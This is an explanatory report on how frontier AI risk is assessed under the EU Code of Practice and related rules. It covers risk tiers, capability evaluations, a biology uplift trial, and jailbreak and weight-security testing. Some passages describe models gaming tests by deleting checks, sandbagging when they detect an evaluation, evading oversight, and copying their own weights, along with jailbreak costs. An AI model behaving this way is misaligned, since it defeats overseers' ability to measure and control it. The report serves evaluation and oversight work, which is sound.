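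Estimates also depend on what the company compares its model with. NIST's draft recommends measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. This is sensible, since a model that repeats a library book adds little danger. But the draft counts existing AI models among those tools, so once one company has released a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds almost nothing. California's law is stricter because it excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

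Companies also use "marginal risk" for clauses, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2025, that let them relax their own requirements when a competitor releases an unsafe system. At a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

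### What a tier must be

To decide whether an estimated risk is acceptable, a company needs something to compare the estimate with. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the company's framework to set risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. These are levels of risk at which particular safeguards become necessary. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, although it may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, a company can use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

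A company could make a tier such as "dangerous biological knowledge" measurable by specifying that a model reaches it when novices who use the model complete twice as many steps of a chosen laboratory procedure as novices who use a search engine. Two teams could then run that study and compare their results.

The rule about an unreached tier requires a company to define a new tier when a model passes the company's highest one, and to describe the safeguards it would need there. Without this rule, a company could run out of tiers just as its models became most dangerous.

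Tiers based on capability work better for weapons risks than for loss of control. A model that could evade human oversight but never tries to is less dangerous than one that tries whenever it has the chance, but a test of ability alone would put both in the same tier. A company can include a model's tendencies in its tier definitions, but these are hard to measure because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

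OpenAI and Anthropic have both defined tiers for biological weapons by whom the model could help. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "High" tier at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's policy of the same period set the comparable tier at an ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not spread it would have met OpenAI's description but arguably not Anthropic's.

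The companies' next tiers differed more. OpenAI's next tier covered a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's covered a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, but the 2025 texts show how two companies can describe nearly the same danger and set different thresholds. A company cannot measure "meaningful" or "significantly" until it ties the word to a test result.

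A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable to release if the safeguards for that tier reduce the risk enough. The company has to explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify that decision for each risk and for all of them together. It has to consider them together because four risks, each slightly below its limit, may add up to more than the company would knowingly accept. The Code doesn't include a method for combining risks, and it is not obvious how to add a risk of manipulation to a risk of nuclear attack.

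### How large the safety margin has to be

A signatory applying its criteria must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error. The model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, for instance because users connect it to better tools. The assessment may be wrong because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or it may be open to doubt because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. The safeguards may stop working once attackers find a way around them. The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. NIST's draft suggests that developers consider leaving a margin, and making it larger where a risk is more severe or less certain.

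In the example above, a company that thinks one input could be ten times too low needs a tenfold margin. Its limit is 5 expected deaths a year, so it should release the model only if its best estimate is 0.5 or less, and the estimate of 2 no longer passes.

With two such inputs, the result could be 100 times too low if both are underestimated. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each error also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range at the same confidence level is 10^√2, or about 26-fold, and the company should release the model only at 0.19 expected deaths or fewer. But these errors are probably not independent. Testers who lack the skill to defeat the safeguards may also fail to draw out the model's full ability, so the company would underestimate both inputs. The margin should then be closer to 100, which lowers the maximum to 0.05 expected deaths.

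A company that uses only tiers can apply the same reasoning to test scores. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of laboratory tasks, and the new model completes 48%. If earlier assessments were 8 points too low on average, and better tools typically add 10 points in the year after release, the company should plan for 66% and put the next tier's safeguards in place now.

A generous safety margin delays useful models and makes companies pay for safeguards they may not need. These burdens are greatest where the least is known, which gives companies a reason to improve their tests, but also to persuade themselves that their tests are already good.

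### Should regulators set the limit?

In the example, the company chose to accept 5 expected deaths a year. It could have chosen 0.5 or 50, and none of these rules specifies which is right. The Code defines acceptance criteria as whatever criteria a signatory uses in its framework to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but it has no figure of its own to compare with the company's. California requires less. The California State Assembly noted in its July 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. NIST's draft refers to the organisation's own "risk tolerances", and allows a developer to revise its plans when changes such as greater expected benefits affect those tolerances.

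Other dangerous industries have numerical targets for risk. US and European aviation authorities advise that a system failure that would be catastrophic for a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If a country had 100 reactors that each just met this benchmark, it could expect about one such case a century, and its citizens could decide whether that was acceptable.

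Nobody can do the same calculation for frontier AI, which is a good reason to want the regulator to set a number. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, say they drafted the chapter on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 companies each accepted 5 expected deaths a year, the public would face 75 even though every company kept to its own limit. Companies also receive the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, so they are badly placed to decide how much risk is reasonable. A common limit would not change when a competitor behaved badly, and it would let outsiders compare companies' decisions.

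One argument against a numerical limit for frontier AI is that it has no record of mass-casualty accidents comparable to the accident record behind the aviation figure. Aviation regulators found roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them: 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9. Much of the danger from frontier AI also comes from people who, unlike faulty aircraft parts, change their methods when a defence works.

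The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI can lower some barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but that substantial uncertainty remains about how much this raises the real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical, and that results on one task may not predict results on another. If the law set a limit of 5 expected deaths, a company that estimated 20 could reach 4.9 just by assuming its safeguards work better, and no regulator could prove it wrong.

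These are strong reasons not to make a single number the test for release, but weaker reasons to let companies set their own limits. A company knows little more about the probability of an attack than a regulator does, so evidence too weak to support a government's figure is also too weak to support a company's. How much risk the public should bear is also partly a question of values, which better evidence would not answer.

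Regulators have less drastic options. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its benchmark to guide judgement, and a plant that misses it doesn't automatically lose its licence. An AI regulator could likewise publish the annual probability of a mass-casualty incident it would tolerate from the whole industry, and ask each company for a probability range and the assumptions behind it. It could also define common capability tiers with minimum safeguards for each. This would avoid the need to estimate probabilities, and the regulator would still set the most important thresholds instead of the companies.

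Either option needs a regulator that can challenge the companies' work. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

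## Testing what a model can do before release

A company that has set risk tiers needs to find out which tier a new model has reached. Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires it to run evaluations that are at least state of the art and that suit both the model and the risk. Testers must examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, what it can reach through tools and other access, and what effects it has. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that they might find unexpected behaviour. California and New York do not prescribe a testing method.

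The detailed standards in Appendix 3 of the Code apply to the full assessment that a company completes before it puts a model on the market. During development, the company can run lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, and these do not have to meet the standards. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, also recommends testing in tiers, with the more rigorous and expensive evaluations reserved for some models. It says safety benchmarks for systemic risks are still being developed.

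### From a threat to a test

If a company worries that a criminal could use its model to break into a hospital's network, testers first have to turn that threat into tasks they can score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and the US. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure and to acknowledge what they leave out. "Hacking ability" is too vague to test, so testers might instead measure whether the model can get from an employee's laptop to the patient database, without human help, on an undefended network. This definition also makes clear that the result will not show how the model copes with defenders.

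The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) found that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of a model's capabilities. A biology question might describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Several answers could be right, so experts write a marking guide, and another language model often does the marking. The International Network recommends checking that model's marks against human marks on a sample of answers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments.

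An agent task gives the model a goal and the tools to pursue it on its own. One of the UK institute's tasks, called The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count the steps the model completes, so they can tell a model that gets halfway from one that fails at the start. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this attack and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing a model could use, its performance rose by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off.

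Red teaming relies on people who change their approach as they learn how the model responds. The British AI Safety Institute used the results of automated tests to direct its experts to the areas most worth probing. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides the work into planning, attacking, and reporting with a plan for improvement. As an example, the Japanese institute carried out and documented a full exercise against a system that looks up documents before it answers. Red teams are good at finding surprises in both a model's abilities and its safeguards. But their results are hard to compare between models, because the attackers get better with practice and rarely repeat exactly the same attack.

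The tasks must also be hard enough. The AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, almost always completed the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites. These tasks would take a person up to 12 hours. Such a result establishes only a minimum for a model's ability, so a company whose next tier lies beyond the hardest task needs a new test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

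Unlike these methods, a human uplift study directly measures how much a model helps a person, which is what the companies' tiers for biological weapons describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

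The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI tools. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

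Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

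Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

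The trial was too small to justify much confidence in its apparently reassuring main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

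Suppose a model reaches a company's tier when it doubles novices' success rate. The company could not determine from this trial whether the models had reached that tier, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (by the standard formula for a two-sided test).

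Novices gained far more from AI in work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biological security. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

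The two studies are consistent if novices lack more than knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. A company that relied on questions alone would probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

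It could also underestimate the danger by relying on the trial. Developers have since replaced the models that Hong and colleagues used with much stronger ones, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. People may get better at using the models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

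### Validity, reproducibility and the people who run the tests

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which scientists look for in any experiment. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. Ways to demonstrate this include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions and reading what the model did. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. A test is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

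A company may have to trade one of these qualities against another. Testers can run an attack on an undefended simulated network hundreds of times and get a precise result, but that result may be a poor guide to how the attack would go at a hospital with a security team. Adding live defenders makes the test more realistic but harder to repeat. Hong and colleagues made their study unusually realistic by using a real laboratory, and protected their comparison from bias by assigning people at random and assessing samples blind. But their participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

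The Code lists ways to show these qualities but does not require every one. Appendix 3.4 is similarly flexible about staff. An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. A PhD or equivalent research experience would count towards that, as would three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation method.

The company must give the testing team adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find faults that lower the scores. Outside testers should have comparable resources.

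The Code also requires enough time for testing, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. That may be plenty for an existing set of questions, but the laboratory trial took about twice as long, not counting data analysis. A company that wants a similar study before release would probably have to run it on an earlier version of the model, then argue that the results still apply to the more capable version it plans to sell.

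### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may show only part of its ability when a tester simply asks it to do something. Bringing out the rest is called elicitation. Testers rewrite the instructions, provide tools such as a command line, let the model work for longer, or select the best of several answers. They can also train the model further or build a scaffold, software that guides the model through a task in repeated steps. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

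Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, with two minimum standards. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested. They must also test the model the way customers are likely to use it, including with similar tools and scaffolds. If the company plans to sell the model as a coding agent that can run programs, a test in which it can only write text would not be enough.

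The company decides whether the likely misuser is a teenager with a free account or a criminal group that can afford to run the model for weeks. The Code is much more specific about theft of a model, describing outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model, even though their resources determine how hard the testers have to try.

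The computing budget has a particularly large effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from cyber tests. Each attempt on the main benchmarks could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Models could revise and resubmit their answers, and when their work became too long, a summary replaced the earlier part. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined attacker could probably get more out of the models.

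Larger budgets substantially improved results in mathematics, expert knowledge, cybersecurity and command-line work. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. Working with the security company Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute had already concluded in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models' cyber abilities.

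The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In the institute's own set of short cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, perhaps because it could not check its answers as it could by running a program.

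The institute also estimated the longest cyber task the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a company's tier began at 8 hours, the same model would be well below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. Both measurements would be correct, but a company that reported only the smaller-budget result would leave out what a better-funded attacker could do.

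Companies have reported some of these choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. According to the paper, Anthropic described flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the model five attempts at each task in some of its weapons-related tests.

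Testers who keep adjusting their instructions until a model does well on a particular set of tasks may end up with instructions that suit only those tasks. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: a handful to see how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to improve the testers' methods, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. With 100 tasks, that could leave just 24 for the measurement the company reports. The network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, and testers with thousands of tasks can set aside a larger share for the final result.

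### How many trials, and how many tries?

Someone has to read the logs of a test before trusting the score. Models sometimes score well without solving the task, for example by finding the answer online or in a file that a tester left behind, or by deleting the check they were supposed to pass. Scores can also be too low because the model refused to answer, misunderstood the format or ran on badly configured servers. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, scan them for cheating with software, and have people check a sample.

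Even an accurate count leaves uncertainty, as in the earlier example of 30 failed attempts to break a safeguard. A short formula gives the limit for any number of trials. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 20 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of being misled, so they find the highest rate that could still produce this result at least 5% of the time:

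p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore be as high as 14%. After 100 trials without a success, the limit is about 3%.

An attacker may try many times, so a small success rate can still matter. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. Testers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. The same model would fail all 20 of the testers' trials about 67% of the time, since 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67. They would probably report that it never succeeded, while an attacker who could afford 50 tries would have better than even odds.

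Evaluators would need about 2,900 trials without a single success to show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is no more than 5%. That many trials may be affordable for a task that takes a few minutes, but would be extremely expensive for an attack that uses 30 million tokens each time.

Whether 50 tries is a fair assumption depends on the threat. A hacker often learns immediately whether an attack worked and can start again. Someone growing cells may lose days and scarce materials with each failure, and may not know which step went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models in some runs, but not others, whether their answers were correct. The feedback helped most on expert-knowledge questions and on one of the software benchmarks. A company that tests only one attempt, or never tells the model whether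 it succeeded, may be assuming a less capable attacker than it intended.

Testers also learn little about other tasks by repeating one task 100 times. A model might always fail at one kind of break-in and usually succeed at another, so testers need a range of tasks as well as repeated trials. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It found that statistical models that account for differences between tasks can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques.

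The Code requires rigorous testing but does not specify how many trials to run, how many attempts to count, how many tokens to allow or how confident the company must be in the result. California and New York don't specify these either. One company could run 20 trials with 2.5 million tokens each and report no successes. Another could test the same model with 50 million tokens, count the best of 50 attempts and report that the model had passed a tier. Both might sincerely believe their tests were careful. To say that the first company had broken a commitment, the AI Office would first have to argue about what the state of the art requires.

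### What the official guidance adds

Guidance from governments and their institutes covers some of these questions, but developers don't have to follow it. NIST's AI 800-2, on good practice for automated benchmarks, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026, and comments closed on 31 March. The International Network was still citing that version in July. In August NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

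Japan's main document is AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (*Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2026). AISI Japan first published it in 2024 and issued version 1.20 on 7 July 2026, mainly to cover AI agents. For that revision, it collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 publications.

| | NIST's AI 800-2 | UK elicitation protocol | Japan's evaluation guide |
|---|---|---|---|
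| Status | Voluntary draft, January 2026 | Checklist for the institute's own experiments, which it has published | Voluntary guide, version 1.20 |
| Subject | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Bringing out a model's full ability | Safety of complete systems built on language models |
| Main steps | Define the aim and choose benchmarks; run them; analyse and report | Set a baseline; run a pilot; try prompts, tools and scaffolds; report failures too | Check ten aspects of safety, and two more for agents |
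| Who does the work | Technical staff at developers, users and outside evaluators | The institute's researchers | Managers who develop or supply the system, with independent experts where useful |
| Repeated testing | Part of its aim of making results reproducible | Consistent experiments that others can compare | At suitable points in development, supply and use |

The Japanese guide has the widest scope. It covers ten general aspects, including harmful output, fairness, privacy, security and data quality, and two more for agents, on how they act on their own and how they affect outside systems. The guide helps companies judge whether a product has sensible protections. But it mostly describes how a well-protected system should look, so a developer could follow it closely and still not know how much its model would help someone build a weapon.

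NIST's draft and the British protocol are closer to what the Code requires. A company could use the draft to choose benchmarks and report the results properly, and the protocol to make sure it had not underestimated the model. Neither is much help to a company planning a study with human participants. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers such studies from design to documentation.

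The UK institute now tests models at several computing budgets and publishes how performance changes between them. It is also trying to identify a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If that works, a regulator could ask companies to test up to that budget, which would be much easier to check than a general promise to use the state of the art.

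### When a model detects the test

These calculations all assume that the model tries as hard in a test as in real use. That may be wrong, because models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

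The International Network warned in July 2026 that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will do so, but the Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model writes that it is being tested, and to discuss how this could affect the result. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure how often that happens.

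The Code treats it as deception when a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms, and requires testers to minimise this risk with state-of-the-art techniques. Testers can make the test more realistic, for example by removing obviously artificial names and files. They can also train a copy of the model to do well on the same kind of task, which may reveal an ability that the original was holding back. Neither technique guarantees that a model has shown everything it can do.

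Running more trials does not correct the error if a model holds back every time it detects a test. Even 2,900 failures could show very precisely how the model behaves in tests but little about its real ability. Poor elicitation causes the same kind of error, because bad instructions or too small a budget will likely lower the result of every trial.

High scores are more conclusive than low ones. Once testers have ruled out cheating, a model that completes a dangerous task is known to be capable of it, but a model that fails might still succeed with different testers, other methods or a larger budget.

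## Testing whether safeguards and security hold

A model that completes dangerous tasks in testing can still be acceptable to release if its safeguards keep users from reaching that ability. In June 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic offered the same model to the public with safeguards, as Fable 5, and to trusted organisations without them, as Claude Mythos. Three days after the public release, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic had to fix the safeguards to get the restriction lifted, but did not have to make the model worse at hacking, and users got the model back on 1 July.

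In the earlier example of expected deaths, the decision to release the model depended on an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards. Testers cannot estimate that chance from a capability test on a version with few safeguards. They have to attack the version that customers will get. As with capability tests, a half-hearted effort makes the model look safer than it is.

### From a usage policy to a tested claim

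The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards as well as capabilities. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step method that developers are not required to follow.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. If a usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, for example, AISI suggests turning that rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also specify which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. It is much easier to stop a teenager with a free account from using the model to break into a hospital's network than to stop a criminal gang with $50,000 to spend.

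The next step is a plan that describes the safeguards. Some, such as refusal training and filters, limit what people with access to the model can do with it. Others, such as identity checks, prevent dangerous people from getting access. The plan should also cover maintenance, such as a process for fixing newly reported jailbreaks.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can have experts attack the model, run existing sets of harmful requests through it, or use software to search for weaknesses. AISI recommends having outsiders either do this testing or assess the developer's own results.

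The experts can attack each safeguard separately or all of them together. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and the model without the filter would answer 10% of all dangerous requests. If these failures are independent, 1% of dangerous requests get an answer. But if the same requests defeat both safeguards, 10% do, and only a test of the complete system would reveal this.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because attackers keep working after release. In February 2026, a year after publishing these principles, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which would have given a developer with older evidence good reason to test again.

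Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into an argument that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI sees value in having outsiders critique this argument and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The Code turns parts of this method into commitments. Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking and attempts to retrain the model. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the company's decision depends on the safeguards, the broader and deeper the testing has to be. A light test of a filter may be enough if the model could do little harm without it, but the company has to test the filter much more thoroughly if nothing else keeps the public from a dangerous ability.

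The company must use state-of-the-art techniques to consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. But neither the Code nor AISI's principles set a pass mark.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe one way to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a developer has experts attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how much the AI would help people who want to cause harm.

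A much simpler calculation with invented figures shows how effort relates to risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year would misuse a model if it were easy, and half of those still trying give up with each hour of work. If a jailbreak takes t hours to find, the number who succeed is

1,000 × 2^(−t)

With a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes, about 890 people get through. With one that takes 7 hours, only about 8 do.

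Suppose someone publishes a working jailbreak for the stronger system, and the company takes three days to block it. Anyone who tries during those days gets through with almost no effort. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, about 8 people (1,000 × 3/365) get through in those three days, as many as would otherwise get through in a whole year. A company therefore needs to measure how quickly it can repair its safeguards as well as how long they resist attack.

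The assumption that people give up at a steady rate is doubtful. The people most determined to cause mass harm may also be the most patient, so the 8 who get through could include most of those the company fears.

### Hours, dollars and what they buy

The 10 minutes and 7 hours in this example come from real tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the time needed to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. AISI likewise found a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find biological misuse jailbreaks between two models released six months apart, but it still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

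Protection also varied by subject. Davies reported that safeguards took 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributed the improvement to engineering investment rather than to smarter models, so a developer cannot expect its next model to be safer simply because it is more capable.

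In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured cost instead of time, testing four leading models under identical conditions to see how cheaply an attacker could get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok failed for $24 in its weakest subject.

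The first two models' success is encouraging, but it does not prove that they are secure. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI used about 1,500 attacks, and its head, Adam Gleave, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. A cost of $14,000 would stop most amateurs, but a well-funded criminal group could spend far more.

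The poor results are harder to excuse because two competitors had already shown that much stronger protection was possible. Google and xAI, the developers of Gemini and Grok, have signed the Code's safety chapter. The Code sets no minimum cost of attack, so a cheap jailbreak does not prove that either company broke its commitments. But the AI Office could reasonably ask why their safeguards were so much weaker than their competitors'.

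Time and cost also don't measure how much harm a successful attacker could do. A jailbreak might produce only textbook facts, or it might give a criminal a working attack on a power grid. Anthropic notes that companies and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it has proposed a framework for discussion.

A company also cannot simply refuse more requests, because security staff and criminals often ask the same questions about software flaws. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. In a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, it would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The Code encourages methods that reduce risk while preserving beneficial uses, but does not specify how many legitimate requests a company may block.

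### Protecting the weights

The results of testing filters and refusals apply only when attackers have to use the company's own service. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it elsewhere without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. The weights can fit on a portable drive. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes.

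Commitment 6 of the Code covers theft, which AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards do not. It requires a company to set a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, "non-state external threats", and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

The non-state attackers are the ten or so professionals mentioned earlier, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Under the Code, they already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This profile closely follows the third of five attacker levels in RAND's report on securing model weights, which the Code cites as relevant guidance. RAND's top two levels cover the operations of leading state hackers. The Code mentions no such level, so a company must decide whether to expect a foreign intelligence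 service, though leaving one out would be hard to justify for the most capable models.

Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models themselves, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The protective measures fall into five groups:

| Area | Main measures in Appendix 4 of the Code |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable drives, prompt software updates |
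| Stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security, restricted access to data centres |
| Software that uses the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, reviewed at least every six months; security reviews of code; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
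| Proof that the defences work | Outside security reviews, simulated break-ins, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that monitors and responds to alerts |

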